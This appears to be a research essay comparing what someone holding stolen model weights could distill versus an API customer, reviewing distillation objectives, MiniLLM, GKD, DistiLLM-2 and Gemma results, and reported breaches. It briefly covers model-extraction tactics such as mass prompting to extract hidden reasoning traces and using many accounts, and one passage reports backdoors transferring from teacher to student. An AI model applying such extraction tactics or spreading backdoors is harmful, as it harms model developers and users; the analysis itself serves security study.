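# Distilling small models from stolen weights and from API outputs

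## What a teacher model can supply, from sampled text to full weights

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers routinely distill their own models. Outsiders can distill someone else's if they buy the teacher's answers through an API or get hold of its weights. An API lets a customer's software send text to a hosted model and get text back. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and RAND, a US research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

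A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, while an API customer usually sees only the text it generates. The thief should therefore be able to train a better small student. How much better depends on what each can observe about the teacher and how much of that a small student can learn.

### From logits to text

Large language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

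$$p(a \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/\tau)}$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when raised. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds, and in each round the model computes a whole distribution but the reader sees only the token drawn from it.

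The model passes text through a stack of layers before computing the logits. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the output does not include these vectors.

Suppose the text so far is "The shop is closed on", and a teacher model gives the next token a 49.5% probability of being "Sunday", 49.5% of being "Monday" and 1% of being "blue". (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.) A customer who receives "Sunday" cannot tell from that one reply that "Monday" was just as likely.

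### Four training objectives

*KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) traces distillation to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small classifiers on synthetic data generated by large models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton and colleagues, 2015) gave the method its usual form for neural networks, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities, including the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. Distillation on generated text goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which trained the student on whole sequences generated by the teacher, a method that requires no probabilities.

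In the formulas below, $p_T$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's. The token at position $t$ of an answer $y$ is $y_t$, and $c_t$ is the prompt plus the answer tokens before $y_t$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher text minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token in an answer the teacher wrote. The student gets no credit for a good alternative. *SODA* (2026) describes this method as the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model.

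With the teacher's probabilities in hand, the student can match those instead. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the two distributions at one position:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a p_T(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_T(a \mid c_t)}{p_S(a \mid c_t)}$$

This formula compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and weights each comparison by the teacher's probability. A student therefore scores badly if it gives low probability to anything the teacher would plausibly write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that an outsider who sees only the sampled token has to treat it as certain, which reduces the formula to ordinary SFT. With unlimited samples, both methods would aim at the same student, but each sampled token leaves out most of the information in the teacher's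 distribution.

The reverse KL divergence swaps the roles:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_a p_S(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_S(a \mid c_t)}{p_T(a \mid c_t)}$$

Now the student's own probabilities weight the loss. The loss is high when the student puts probability on tokens the teacher rates as unlikely, but, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes, there is almost no penalty for missing good options the student never tries.

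The difference matters because a small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly and has to be wrong somewhere. Take two imperfect students of the shop-hours teacher:

| | "Sunday" | "Monday" | "blue" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

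Student B, which covers both of the teacher's answers but produces nonsense 40% of the time, has the lower forward KL. Student A has the lower reverse KL, since it has dropped "Monday" but rarely produces nonsense. Swift and Psounis describe the same pattern in real models, where forward KL tends to produce diverse but potentially nonsensical responses and reverse KL narrower, more accurate ones.

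All of this leaves open whose text the student trains on. SFT on the teacher's answers is off-policy: the student practises on text it did not write. Once deployed, it has to continue from its own sentences, mistakes included, and it may never have seen a teacher recover from such a mistake. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite an older result from imitation learning in which a small error rate on the expert's examples can, in the worst case, lead to a total cost that grows with the square of the sequence length. On-policy distillation moves the lesson to the student's own text:

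$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

The student answers a prompt $x$, the teacher computes its probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student chose and computes

$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

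Training makes a token more likely when $r_t$ is positive, meaning the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely when $r_t$ is negative. $r_t$ therefore serves as a reward for each token, whereas a reward for the finished answer gives only one signal for the whole text.

### Levels of access

Researchers call a method white-box if it uses the teacher's probabilities, activations or weights, and black-box if it uses only the teacher's text. This division is too coarse for comparing someone who stole the weights with an API customer, because there are several levels of access between sampled text and full weights.

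| What someone can obtain | Who normally has it | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Any API customer | SFT on the answers |
| Answers with reasoning traces (the working before the answer) | Anyone running the model; customers of APIs that show the working | SFT on the working as well |
| Top-k log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities of the k likeliest tokens) | Customers of some APIs | Approximate forward KL on the teacher's text |
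| Scores for text the student wrote | Anyone running the model; few API customers | On-policy distillation with $r_t$ |
| Full logits | Anyone running the model | Forward or reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, on any text |
| Hidden states | Anyone running the model | Matching the teacher's internal layers |
| The weights | The owner, a thief, and everyone if the developer publishes them | All of the above, plus cutting the teacher down, starting the student from its parameters, or retraining the teacher |

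Most customers of today's leading proprietary models have only the access described in the top row or two. *SODA* names GPT-5 and Claude as teachers that supply only generated text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most frontier models do not expose logits. Text-only training can go beyond plain SFT. Song and Zheng describe methods in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student accordingly, and others that turn the differences between the two into a written rubric. These methods respond to what the student currently writes, but they judge the whole response and do not recover the teacher's per-token probabilities.

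Reasoning traces are still text, so they need no new training method, but they are a separate level because providers often hide or summarise them. TechInformed reports that Google disrupted a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning, which suggests that whoever sent them thought the traces were worth considerable effort. Someone who steals the weights can run the model and read the traces directly, because a model that reasons in text has to generate its trace before it can answer.

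Top-k log-probabilities drop the tail of the distribution. This may not matter much, because researchers with complete access often drop it too. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) trains with the 16 top tokens at each position, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions top-k logits as a way to save storage. An API customer usually has less choice of text. These researchers can get the teacher's probabilities at any position in anything the student has written, whereas a typical log-probability option covers only tokens that the API itself generates. A customer could try to get round this by submitting the student's answer one prefix at a time and requesting one more token each time. That is slow, and it works only if the API lets customers supply the beginning of the model's reply.

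On-policy distillation can work with a single number per token, the teacher's score for the student's text. But a negative $r_t$ discourages a token without indicating a better one. Song and Zheng explain that the update then raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already assigns them. A token that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student therefore barely gains. Full logits fix this by showing which other tokens have high probability under the teacher.

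*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the standard white-box methods for matching probabilities all assume that teacher and student share a vocabulary. Stealing the weights does not remove this requirement. If the student divides text into different tokens, the teacher's probabilities refer to tokens the student does not have. Song and Zheng warn that aligning the token boundaries does not by itself produce a valid translation of the probabilities. A thief can avoid the problem by giving the student the teacher's vocabulary, but this rules out most ready-made students from other model families.

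Hidden states are harder to use than logits. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) observes that aligning them often requires complex, architecture-dependent layer matching. If the teacher's and student's vectors differ in length, a projection from one space to the other also has to be learned. Swift and Psounis measured the benefit of using hidden states with a teacher of 2.8 billion parameters, an already trained student of 1.4 billion from the same Pythia family, and 100 million tokens of further training. Conventional distillation on output probabilities did not improve the student's average score over nine benchmarks, which was 0.4236 before and 0.4232 after. Also matching the running vector that passes from layer to layer raised the score to 0.4291. Their own method, which matches the outputs of further components inside each layer and uses a different divergence,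 reached 0.4358. TED, an earlier method that also used internal states, scored 0.4154, below the untouched student.

I would not read much into gaps this small between models this small, but it seems fair to conclude that internal states can help where output probabilities alone do not, though access to them does not guarantee a benefit.

### Three advantages of holding the weights

A thief has three advantages over an API customer: a richer signal for each token, unlimited private queries, and trained parameters to start from. These are easy to confuse, but they have different substitutes, and an experiment often measures only one of them.

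Full weights give access to logits and hidden states, which carry more information than sampled text. API customers can get part of this information when the API returns log-probabilities. To measure the benefit of probabilities alone, an experimenter would keep the teacher, student and prompts the same and vary only whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities.

A thief with the weights can query the teacher as often as their hardware allows, which would be valuable even if they never looked at a logit. They could generate a hundred answers to every question, discard the ones that fail a check, and train on the rest with plain SFT. An API customer pays for each request, and the provider can monitor what they do. Van Duijn and colleagues note that most commercial terms of service explicitly forbid using the outputs to train competing models, so a provider that notices has grounds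 to close the account. Customers can partly make up for these limits with money, patience and a large number of accounts. How much money helps depends on API prices relative to the cost of running the teacher.

The third advantage is that a thief can edit the teacher's parameters, deleting layers or other components (called pruning) and retraining what remains. When Swift and Psounis started students as shallower copies of the teacher, the students performed very poorly on the available training budget. Earlier researchers who succeeded with shallow copies had put them through full pre-training afterwards. Swift and Psounis got better results by starting from a small model that somebody else had already trained and published. A customer with no access to the teacher's parameters can do the same, so a pruned teacher should be compared with a good open-weight model of the same size rather than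 with a randomly initialised network, which would be too weak a baseline.

A thief who has the weights can also retrain the teacher before distilling it, which an API customer generally cannot do. Song and Zheng describe several methods that prepare a teacher to continue from a student's flawed text, since a strong model can give poor guidance when it starts partway through reasoning it would never have generated.

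### Why a thief would want a smaller model

The stolen model already works, so the obvious way to use it is to run it. Distillation would waste effort for someone who wants the strongest possible answers to a few important questions, because the student will usually be worse than the original.

The main reason to train a student is that it costs less to run. A large model needs expensive hardware for every token it writes, and a thief who wants to serve many users, run thousands of agents or put the model on a phone pays that cost repeatedly. Training a student is a one-time expense that pays off once the total saved on tokens exceeds it. Swift and Psounis cite distilled models that run on a workstation and outperform models with 15 times as many parameters. Concealment may be a second motive. A student with its own architecture would probably be harder to identify as stolen than a copy of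 the original file, although its behaviour might still reveal its origin.

A stolen frontier model may also be too strong to be a good teacher. Song and Zheng report work by Busbridge and colleagues, who fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from its size, the amount of training text and the quality of its teacher. For a fixed student and training budget, better teachers help up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. This effect is called the capacity gap. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a version of it for reasoning, in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning traces than from a frontier model's long, elaborate ones. The thief can partly adjust for the gap, since a larger training budget changes which teacher works best.

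### No known theft to study

A search of news coverage up to November 2026 found no confirmed case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights and then distilling from them. It may have happened without becoming public, since a thief would have reason to keep it secret.

The nearest recent case is that of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, which hackers breached twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data" among the material they reached. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. It connects the incident with criminals who resell unauthorised access to language models, which does not require training a student model. Incomplete weights may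 also be of little use, since a network with missing layers does not produce sensible output. In September 2026, material from the French developer Mistral was on sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) describes the material as code and reports that Mistral denied a new breach.

The public allegations by companies and governments concern distillation through APIs. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced hacking teams, often working for states), but had dealt with frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September US agencies were accusing six China-based firms of large distillation campaigns against American models.

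Evidence about what a thief could do with stolen weights has to come from people who held weights legitimately. Developers who distill their own models have everything a thief would have, plus the training data, the original code and the engineers who built the teacher, so their results are best read as an optimistic estimate of what a thief could do. Experiments with open-weight models come closer, because an outsider who downloads one has much the same files as a thief would. A researcher can also train one student on the teacher's probabilities and another on its text alone, then compare them. But researchers usually pick a teacher and student that share a vocabulary, which makes white-box training look easier than a thief might find it. Training on text is also easier in these experiments, because there are no account bans or hidden reasoning traces. I don't know which of these biases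 is larger, and it probably varies from case to case.

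## The same teacher with and without its probabilities: MiniLLM and later tests

Several tests since 2023 come close to isolating the value of a teacher's probabilities. Adding those probabilities to a fixed set of answers usually helps only a little. Students improve much more when the teacher scores text the students generated and, in some tests, when training uses reverse KL instead of forward KL. Both methods need probabilities that most API customers cannot get.

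### MiniLLM and GKD

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, worked with three families of open-weight models: GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. They fine-tuned a large model from each family on about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers, then used it to teach smaller models from the same family. They compared four kinds of training:

- SFT on the human answers, with no teacher
- the same human answers, with the student matching the teacher's probabilities at every token (forward KL)
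- SFT on answers the teacher wrote, which an API customer could also do
- MiniLLM, their own method, in which the student writes the answers and training minimises the reverse KL

On three of the test sets, GPT-4 gave marks from 1 to 10 to each student's answers and to a set of reference answers. A student's score is its total as a percentage of the reference total. Averaging the three test sets gives:

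| Student (teacher) | Human answers | Human answers + probabilities | Teacher's text | MiniLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 340M (1.5B) | 44.6 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 760M (1.5B) | 44.0 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| OPT 1.3B (13B) | 43.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| OPT 2.7B (13B) | 46.4 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 6.7B (13B) | 60.5 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA 7B (13B) | 67.9 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

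In five of the six rows, training on the teacher's probabilities for fixed answers and training on its plain text give scores within 1.3 points of each other. For OPT 2.7B, training on probabilities scores about 6 points higher. MiniLLM scores higher than training on teacher text in every row, by 0.9 to 9.7 points.

The middle two columns differ in who wrote the answers as well as in the signal, so they are not a perfect match. They also don't show one case where probabilities seem to have mattered a lot. On SST2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the LLaMA student trained on probabilities scored 84.7% and the one trained on teacher text scored 66.5%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, their scores were less than a point apart.

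MiniLLM was hard to train even with access to the teacher's probabilities. Small students learned to produce some repetitive or very short strings to which the teacher gives high probabilities. Gu and colleagues countered this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling, at a weight of 20%, and by correcting for answer length. For the smallest GPT-2 student, removing the first fix cut its score for overlap with the human answers (Rouge-L) from 24.6 to 20.4, and removing the second cut it to 14.7. The recipe also begins with SFT on the human answers and adds some general text, so MiniLLM's lead comes from the whole recipe and not from reverse KL alone.

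At about the same time, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed GKD in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. GKD is a simpler form of on-policy distillation that can use forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two. They distilled a T5 teacher of about 3 billion parameters into T5 students of 77, 250 and 800 million, and started every method from the same fine-tuned student.

On-policy training improved these students 2.1 times as much as the older methods on news summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school maths problems. The older methods included SFT on teacher text and matching probabilities on fixed answers. Large ratios can reflect small absolute gains. In translation, the teacher scored 28 and began only 2.4 points ahead of the smallest student.

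### Newer models

T5 and GPT-2 are very weak by today's standards, so the pattern may not hold for better students. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models from 2023 and 2024, using 50,000 prompts. The win rates below show how often a GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, averaged over three test sets.

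| Teacher and student | Student before | Probabilities, off-policy | Teacher's text | GKD (on-policy) | DistiLLM-2 | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B to 1.5B | 30.3 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B to Danube2 1.8B | 27.0 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 28.6 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 90.2 |

The off-policy columns are again almost identical, with text very slightly ahead in all three rows. GKD beats teacher text by 11 to 19 points. DistiLLM-2 does better still by applying a form of forward KL to the teacher's answers, which raises the probability of good tokens, and a form of reverse KL to the student's answers, which lowers the probability of bad ones.

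However, a thief might still gain from the teacher's probabilities without on-policy text, provided they used the right formula. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* compares methods for training several students on the same human answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored an average Rouge-L of 24.95 with SFT, 26.56 with forward KL and 31.70 with reverse KL. It scored 28.14 with GKD, which had the student write answers. With OpenLLaMA2 and GPT-2 students, forward KL was within 0.3 points of SFT, while reverse KL gained about 3.6.

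Swift and Psounis ran a newer test of probabilities on fixed text in their KDFP experiments, though with older models. Their Pythia student averaged 0.4232 after matching the teacher's output probabilities, and a copy trained on the same text with no teacher averaged 0.4227, a negligible difference. Switching to a teacher of 6.9 billion parameters left the student's average at 0.4232. However, the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage, because all the students scored around 23–24% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

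*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) makes the most closely matched comparison of text and logits, but it measures the transfer of backdoors rather than ability. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear when the input contains a particular trigger. Students trained on the teacher's text alone recovered 77% of the effect of full distillation in a Qwen setting and 49% in a Llama setting. In five of the six runs, three per setting, the student with logits picked up more of the backdoor than the text-only student, by more than chance would explain. Logits therefore transmit more than text does, at least when the student is learning a peculiarity of the teacher, which may depend on small differences in probability that hardly affect the quality of an ordinary answer.

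### Why probabilities add so little to fixed text

A full set of probabilities contains far more information than a sampled token, so these near-ties need explaining. Much of the explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, SFT on the teacher's text and forward KL aim at the same student. To see why, take one position in an answer, with context $c$, and split the forward KL into two sums:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a p_T(a \mid c)\log p_T(a \mid c) \;-\; \sum_a p_T(a \mid c)\log p_S(a \mid c)$$

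The first sum involves only the teacher and stays constant while the student trains. If $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training responds to) is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}} = -\sum_a p_T(a \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(a \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y \mid c)\big]$$

The expression in the last bracket is the SFT gradient for a token $y$ that the teacher sampled. The gradient from a single draw may point in a poor direction, but its expected value is the forward KL gradient, so SFT gives an unbiased one-sample estimate of that gradient. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and describes SFT as off-policy distillation with sampled tokens. The result requires the customer to sample at temperature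 1 and keep every output. Discarding wrong answers changes the distribution the student is trained to match, and quite possibly produces a better student.

Suppose the teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and an untrained student gives each of them 0.25. With full probabilities, the gradient for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives −0.35, 0, 0.15 and 0.20. Training moves against the gradient, so the first token's logit rises and the last two fall. With SFT, if the teacher samples the first token, the gradient is −0.75 for that token and 0.25 for each of the others. If it samples the last token, which happens one time in twenty, the update pushes the student strongly towards the teacher's least likely token. The average of the four possible SFT gradients, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, equals the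 gradient with full probabilities.

The difference is noise, and for rare tokens it is considerable. Suppose someone tries to estimate a token's probability $p$ by sampling from the same prefix $n$ times and counting. The standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For this to equal a tenth of $p$ itself, they need

$$n = \frac{100\,(1-p)}{p}$$

| Teacher's probability | Samples needed |
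| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 300 |
| 0.10 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 1,900 |

A single vector of logits gives all four numbers exactly. On this reckoning the thief's advantage looks like a factor of nearly two thousand.

The real saving must be much smaller, because a neural network does not learn each prefix separately. "The shop is closed on" and "The museum is shut on" lead to similar next tokens, and an update from one changes the student's predictions for the other. If a thousand prefixes have roughly the same next-token distribution, two samples from each provide 2,000 draws. SFT works even though most long prefixes occur only once in a training set. Many tokens also need few samples. When the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.99, the formula gives a sample count of about one. Logits should help most where the next token is hard to predict, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026)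 reports this pattern in pre-training, where distillation improved predictions most on hard tokens.

Noise can't be the full explanation, though. If it were, probabilities should have done well with MiniLLM's 12,500 examples, since there was so little text to average the noise over. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) also reports that a mixture of sampled text and probabilities trains better students than either alone. If noise were the only difference, adding sampled tokens to exact probabilities should make students worse. One possible reason is that a small student benefits from a simpler target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that training on whole generated answers often makes what the student has to learn less ambiguous.

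Liu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the amount of information per token limits students. In on-policy distillation with Qwen3 models, they kept the teacher's score for only one or two tokens in each answer, as little as 0.05% of the total. When they chose the tokens with the most extreme scores, the students usually matched or outperformed students trained on every score. But finding those tokens requires scoring the whole answer, so this does not reduce the access required.

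Text sampled from the teacher is a much worse substitute for its probabilities in on-policy training than in forward KL training. On-policy training needs the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, and a weak student often chooses tokens the teacher would almost never write. By the formula above, estimating a probability of 0.001 to the same accuracy takes about 100,000 samples for a single token in one answer. Pooling helps less here because ordinary teacher text rarely shows what the teacher would write after the student's mistakes.

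### Would the on-policy advantage survive a stricter test?

This question is about small students, but the methods that need the teacher's probabilities also have more of an advantage with small students. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains that forward and reverse KL give the same result only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the best solution. Under forward KL, a limited student has to use some of its capacity to fit the teacher's long tail of unlikely tokens. In MiniLLM's OPT results, the lead over training on teacher text falls from more than 9 points for the two smaller students to under 3 for the largest, which would fit this explanation. The GPT-2 results show the opposite trend, so the pattern is uncertain.

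The teachers in these tests were also small. In the ability tests above that include a student trained on teacher text, the largest teacher had 13 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter student with teachers of 1.8, 7 and 14 billion, and results for both GKD and DistiLLM-2 improved with each larger teacher. That is mildly encouraging for a thief, but a frontier model is much larger than any of these teachers, and the experiment had no text-only student for comparison.

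A more obvious worry is that the models used as judges may reward style. The other evidence mostly agrees with them. Volunteers who compared answers from the LLaMA students in Gu and colleagues' experiment preferred MiniLLM to every baseline, and GKD's gains on school maths problems were measured by checking final answers. The size of the win-rate gaps is harder to trust. For maths and code, Ko and colleagues report that on-policy GKD improved on the starting student by only 3 to 8 percentage points, and they did not train a student on teacher text for those tasks.

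Sampling temperature probably exaggerates the benefit of reverse KL. Both MiniLLM and the token-adaptive experiments sampled the students' answers at temperature 1, where a student with a long tail will sometimes pick a bad token and then have to continue from it. Reverse KL trims the tail, and lowering the temperature has a similar effect. In the token-adaptive experiments, the Qwen2 student trained with reverse KL outscored its own teacher, 31.70 to 30.29, which suggests that narrow distributions score better on this test. Agarwal and colleagues found that the quality differences between divergences shrank as the temperature fell, and that on summarisation the choice hardly mattered when the student always took its most likely token. On-policy training still beat the older methods even then, so its benefit looks less dependent on temperature.

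Most of these comparisons come from people promoting a new method, who have less reason to tune the baselines carefully. In the DistiLLM-2 experiments, ImitKD, an older method that mixes fixed text with the student's own, scored within 1.5 points of training on plain teacher text for all three students, while GKD scored far higher. This looks odd because Agarwal and colleagues describe ImitKD as a special case of GKD with forward KL and about half the text from the student, and in their own tests such mixtures consistently beat fixed text. The choice of divergence or the implementation might explain the discrepancy.

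*LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* describes its baselines as meticulously tuned, but the hyperparameter search covered the distillation methods, and the main experiments then used a single learning rate and batch size, which may suit reverse KL but not SFT. The comparison also doesn't account for training speed. On the same hardware, reverse KL on fixed text processed 8.21 examples per second and GKD processed 1.56, because the student has to generate text during GKD training. A fair comparison for someone with limited hardware would give the off-policy student about five times as much text.

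The most important open question for an API customer is whether more text would close the gap, and the existing evidence is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues gave on-policy GKD 5% of a summarisation dataset, without the human summaries, and it beat students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the full dataset. That suggests twenty times as much fixed text does not make up for the lack of on-policy training, at least for a 77-million-parameter student sampled at temperature 1. In contrast, when Swift and Psounis raised their training text from 100 to 500 million tokens, plain fine-tuning reached 0.4263 and their full method, which includes internal activations, reached 0.4264, so the advantage of seeing inside the teacher disappeared. This was partly because their method got worse with more text, which makes the result hard to interpret.

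A determined customer would buy many answers to each prompt, throw out the bad ones and train on the rest, but neither experiment tests this. More text of this kind would average out the sampling noise. It would do less about the student's lack of training on its own mistakes, though a student trained on enough good answers may make fewer of them.

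## Gemma: full probability distributions during pre-training

Most of the students in those tests had already finished pre-training when distillation began, and the teacher's probabilities for fixed text helped them little. Google instead trains small models in its open-weight Gemma family on a larger model's probabilities during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code and scientific articles. The gain looks much bigger at this stage, but Google compared its distilled student with one that had no teacher, not with one that learned from the teacher's text.

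### Gemma 2 with and without a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model reads a passage, and training raises the probability it gives to whichever token actually comes next. In the version that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, the teacher reads the same passage, and at each position the student minimises

$$-\sum_a p_T(a \mid c_t)\,\log p_S(a \mid c_t)$$

Apart from a term that depends only on the teacher, this is the forward KL divergence. Neither model writes anything.

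Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way on 2 trillion tokens and a 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion. It used a teacher for these models to get more out of each token, because small models were improving very slowly with longer training. It trained the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, without a teacher.

To measure the benefit, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the distilled one 67.7. A second experiment kept the 7-billion teacher and varied the size of the student. It measured perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

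| Student's parameters | Ordinary training | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The distilled student with 400 million parameters does as well as a student with a billion parameters trained without distillation. The relative gain grows from about 9% to 12% as the student gets larger, but the figures are whole numbers, so rounding could explain the trend. Even the smallest student benefited from a teacher 35 times its size.

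Both students in the benchmark comparison trained on the same amount of text, but the distilled one used more compute because the teacher also had to run. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. By that rule, each token took about 12 billion operations to train the 2-billion-parameter student and another 14 billion to run the teacher. With the same total compute, a student without a teacher could have trained on a little more than twice as much text.

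More importantly, the 7.4-point gain doesn't measure the thief's lead over an API customer. The customer can't get the teacher's probabilities for a web page, but can pay the teacher to write new training text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* notes that recent industrial models rely mainly on such synthetic text. Google used both the teacher's probabilities and teacher-written text for Gemma 2. After pre-training, it fine-tuned the models on answers mostly from a larger teacher and also ran on-policy distillation.

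The large benefit from the probabilities is still surprising, because they did almost nothing for Swift and Psounis's student. That student had already finished pre-training and was then trained on 100 million more tokens, whereas Google's was trained from scratch on 5,000 times as many. Web text is probably also less predictable than the curated answers in most fine-tuning tests, so replacing one observed token with a whole distribution removes more noise. And if the teacher was trained on text that the student never sees, its probabilities can pass on some of what it learned from that text.

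*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, by Lu and Liu at Princeton, reports a smaller gain. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers and trained it on 50 billion tokens. The best teacher raised accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% in relative terms, or less than two percentage points on a baseline of about 40%. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed, raised accuracy by 1.5%, so some of the benefit doesn't require a stronger model. Google's test used ten times as much text and different benchmarks, so the two results may not conflict.

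### What later models kept and dropped

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) extends distillation to all four sizes in the family, from 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens to 27 billion trained on 14 trillion. The student learns from only a small part of each teacher distribution. At each position, Google samples 256 of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 0.1%, favouring those to which the teacher assigns higher probabilities. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining 256 probabilities to sum to one.

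Others also keep only part of the distribution to save storage. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) describes keeping only the top 128 logits as typical, and cites earlier experiments in which the number kept made little difference. Truncation can introduce some bias, but a thief evidently doesn't need the full distribution for this method.

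The Gemma 3 report does not name the pre-training teacher. Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so a Gemini model could serve as the teacher without a vocabulary mismatch. A thief could likewise give a new student the stolen model's vocabulary, but the vocabulary table can take up a large share of a very small student's parameters. It takes up 302 million parameters in Gemma 3's 1-billion-parameter model, and Guigon and colleagues switched to a vocabulary of 32,000 for their small students.

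Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's and gives no new comparison of training with and without a teacher. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on text benchmarks. It is hard to credit distillation with much of that improvement, because Gemma 3 was already distilled and Gemma 4 can write a reasoning trace before it answers.

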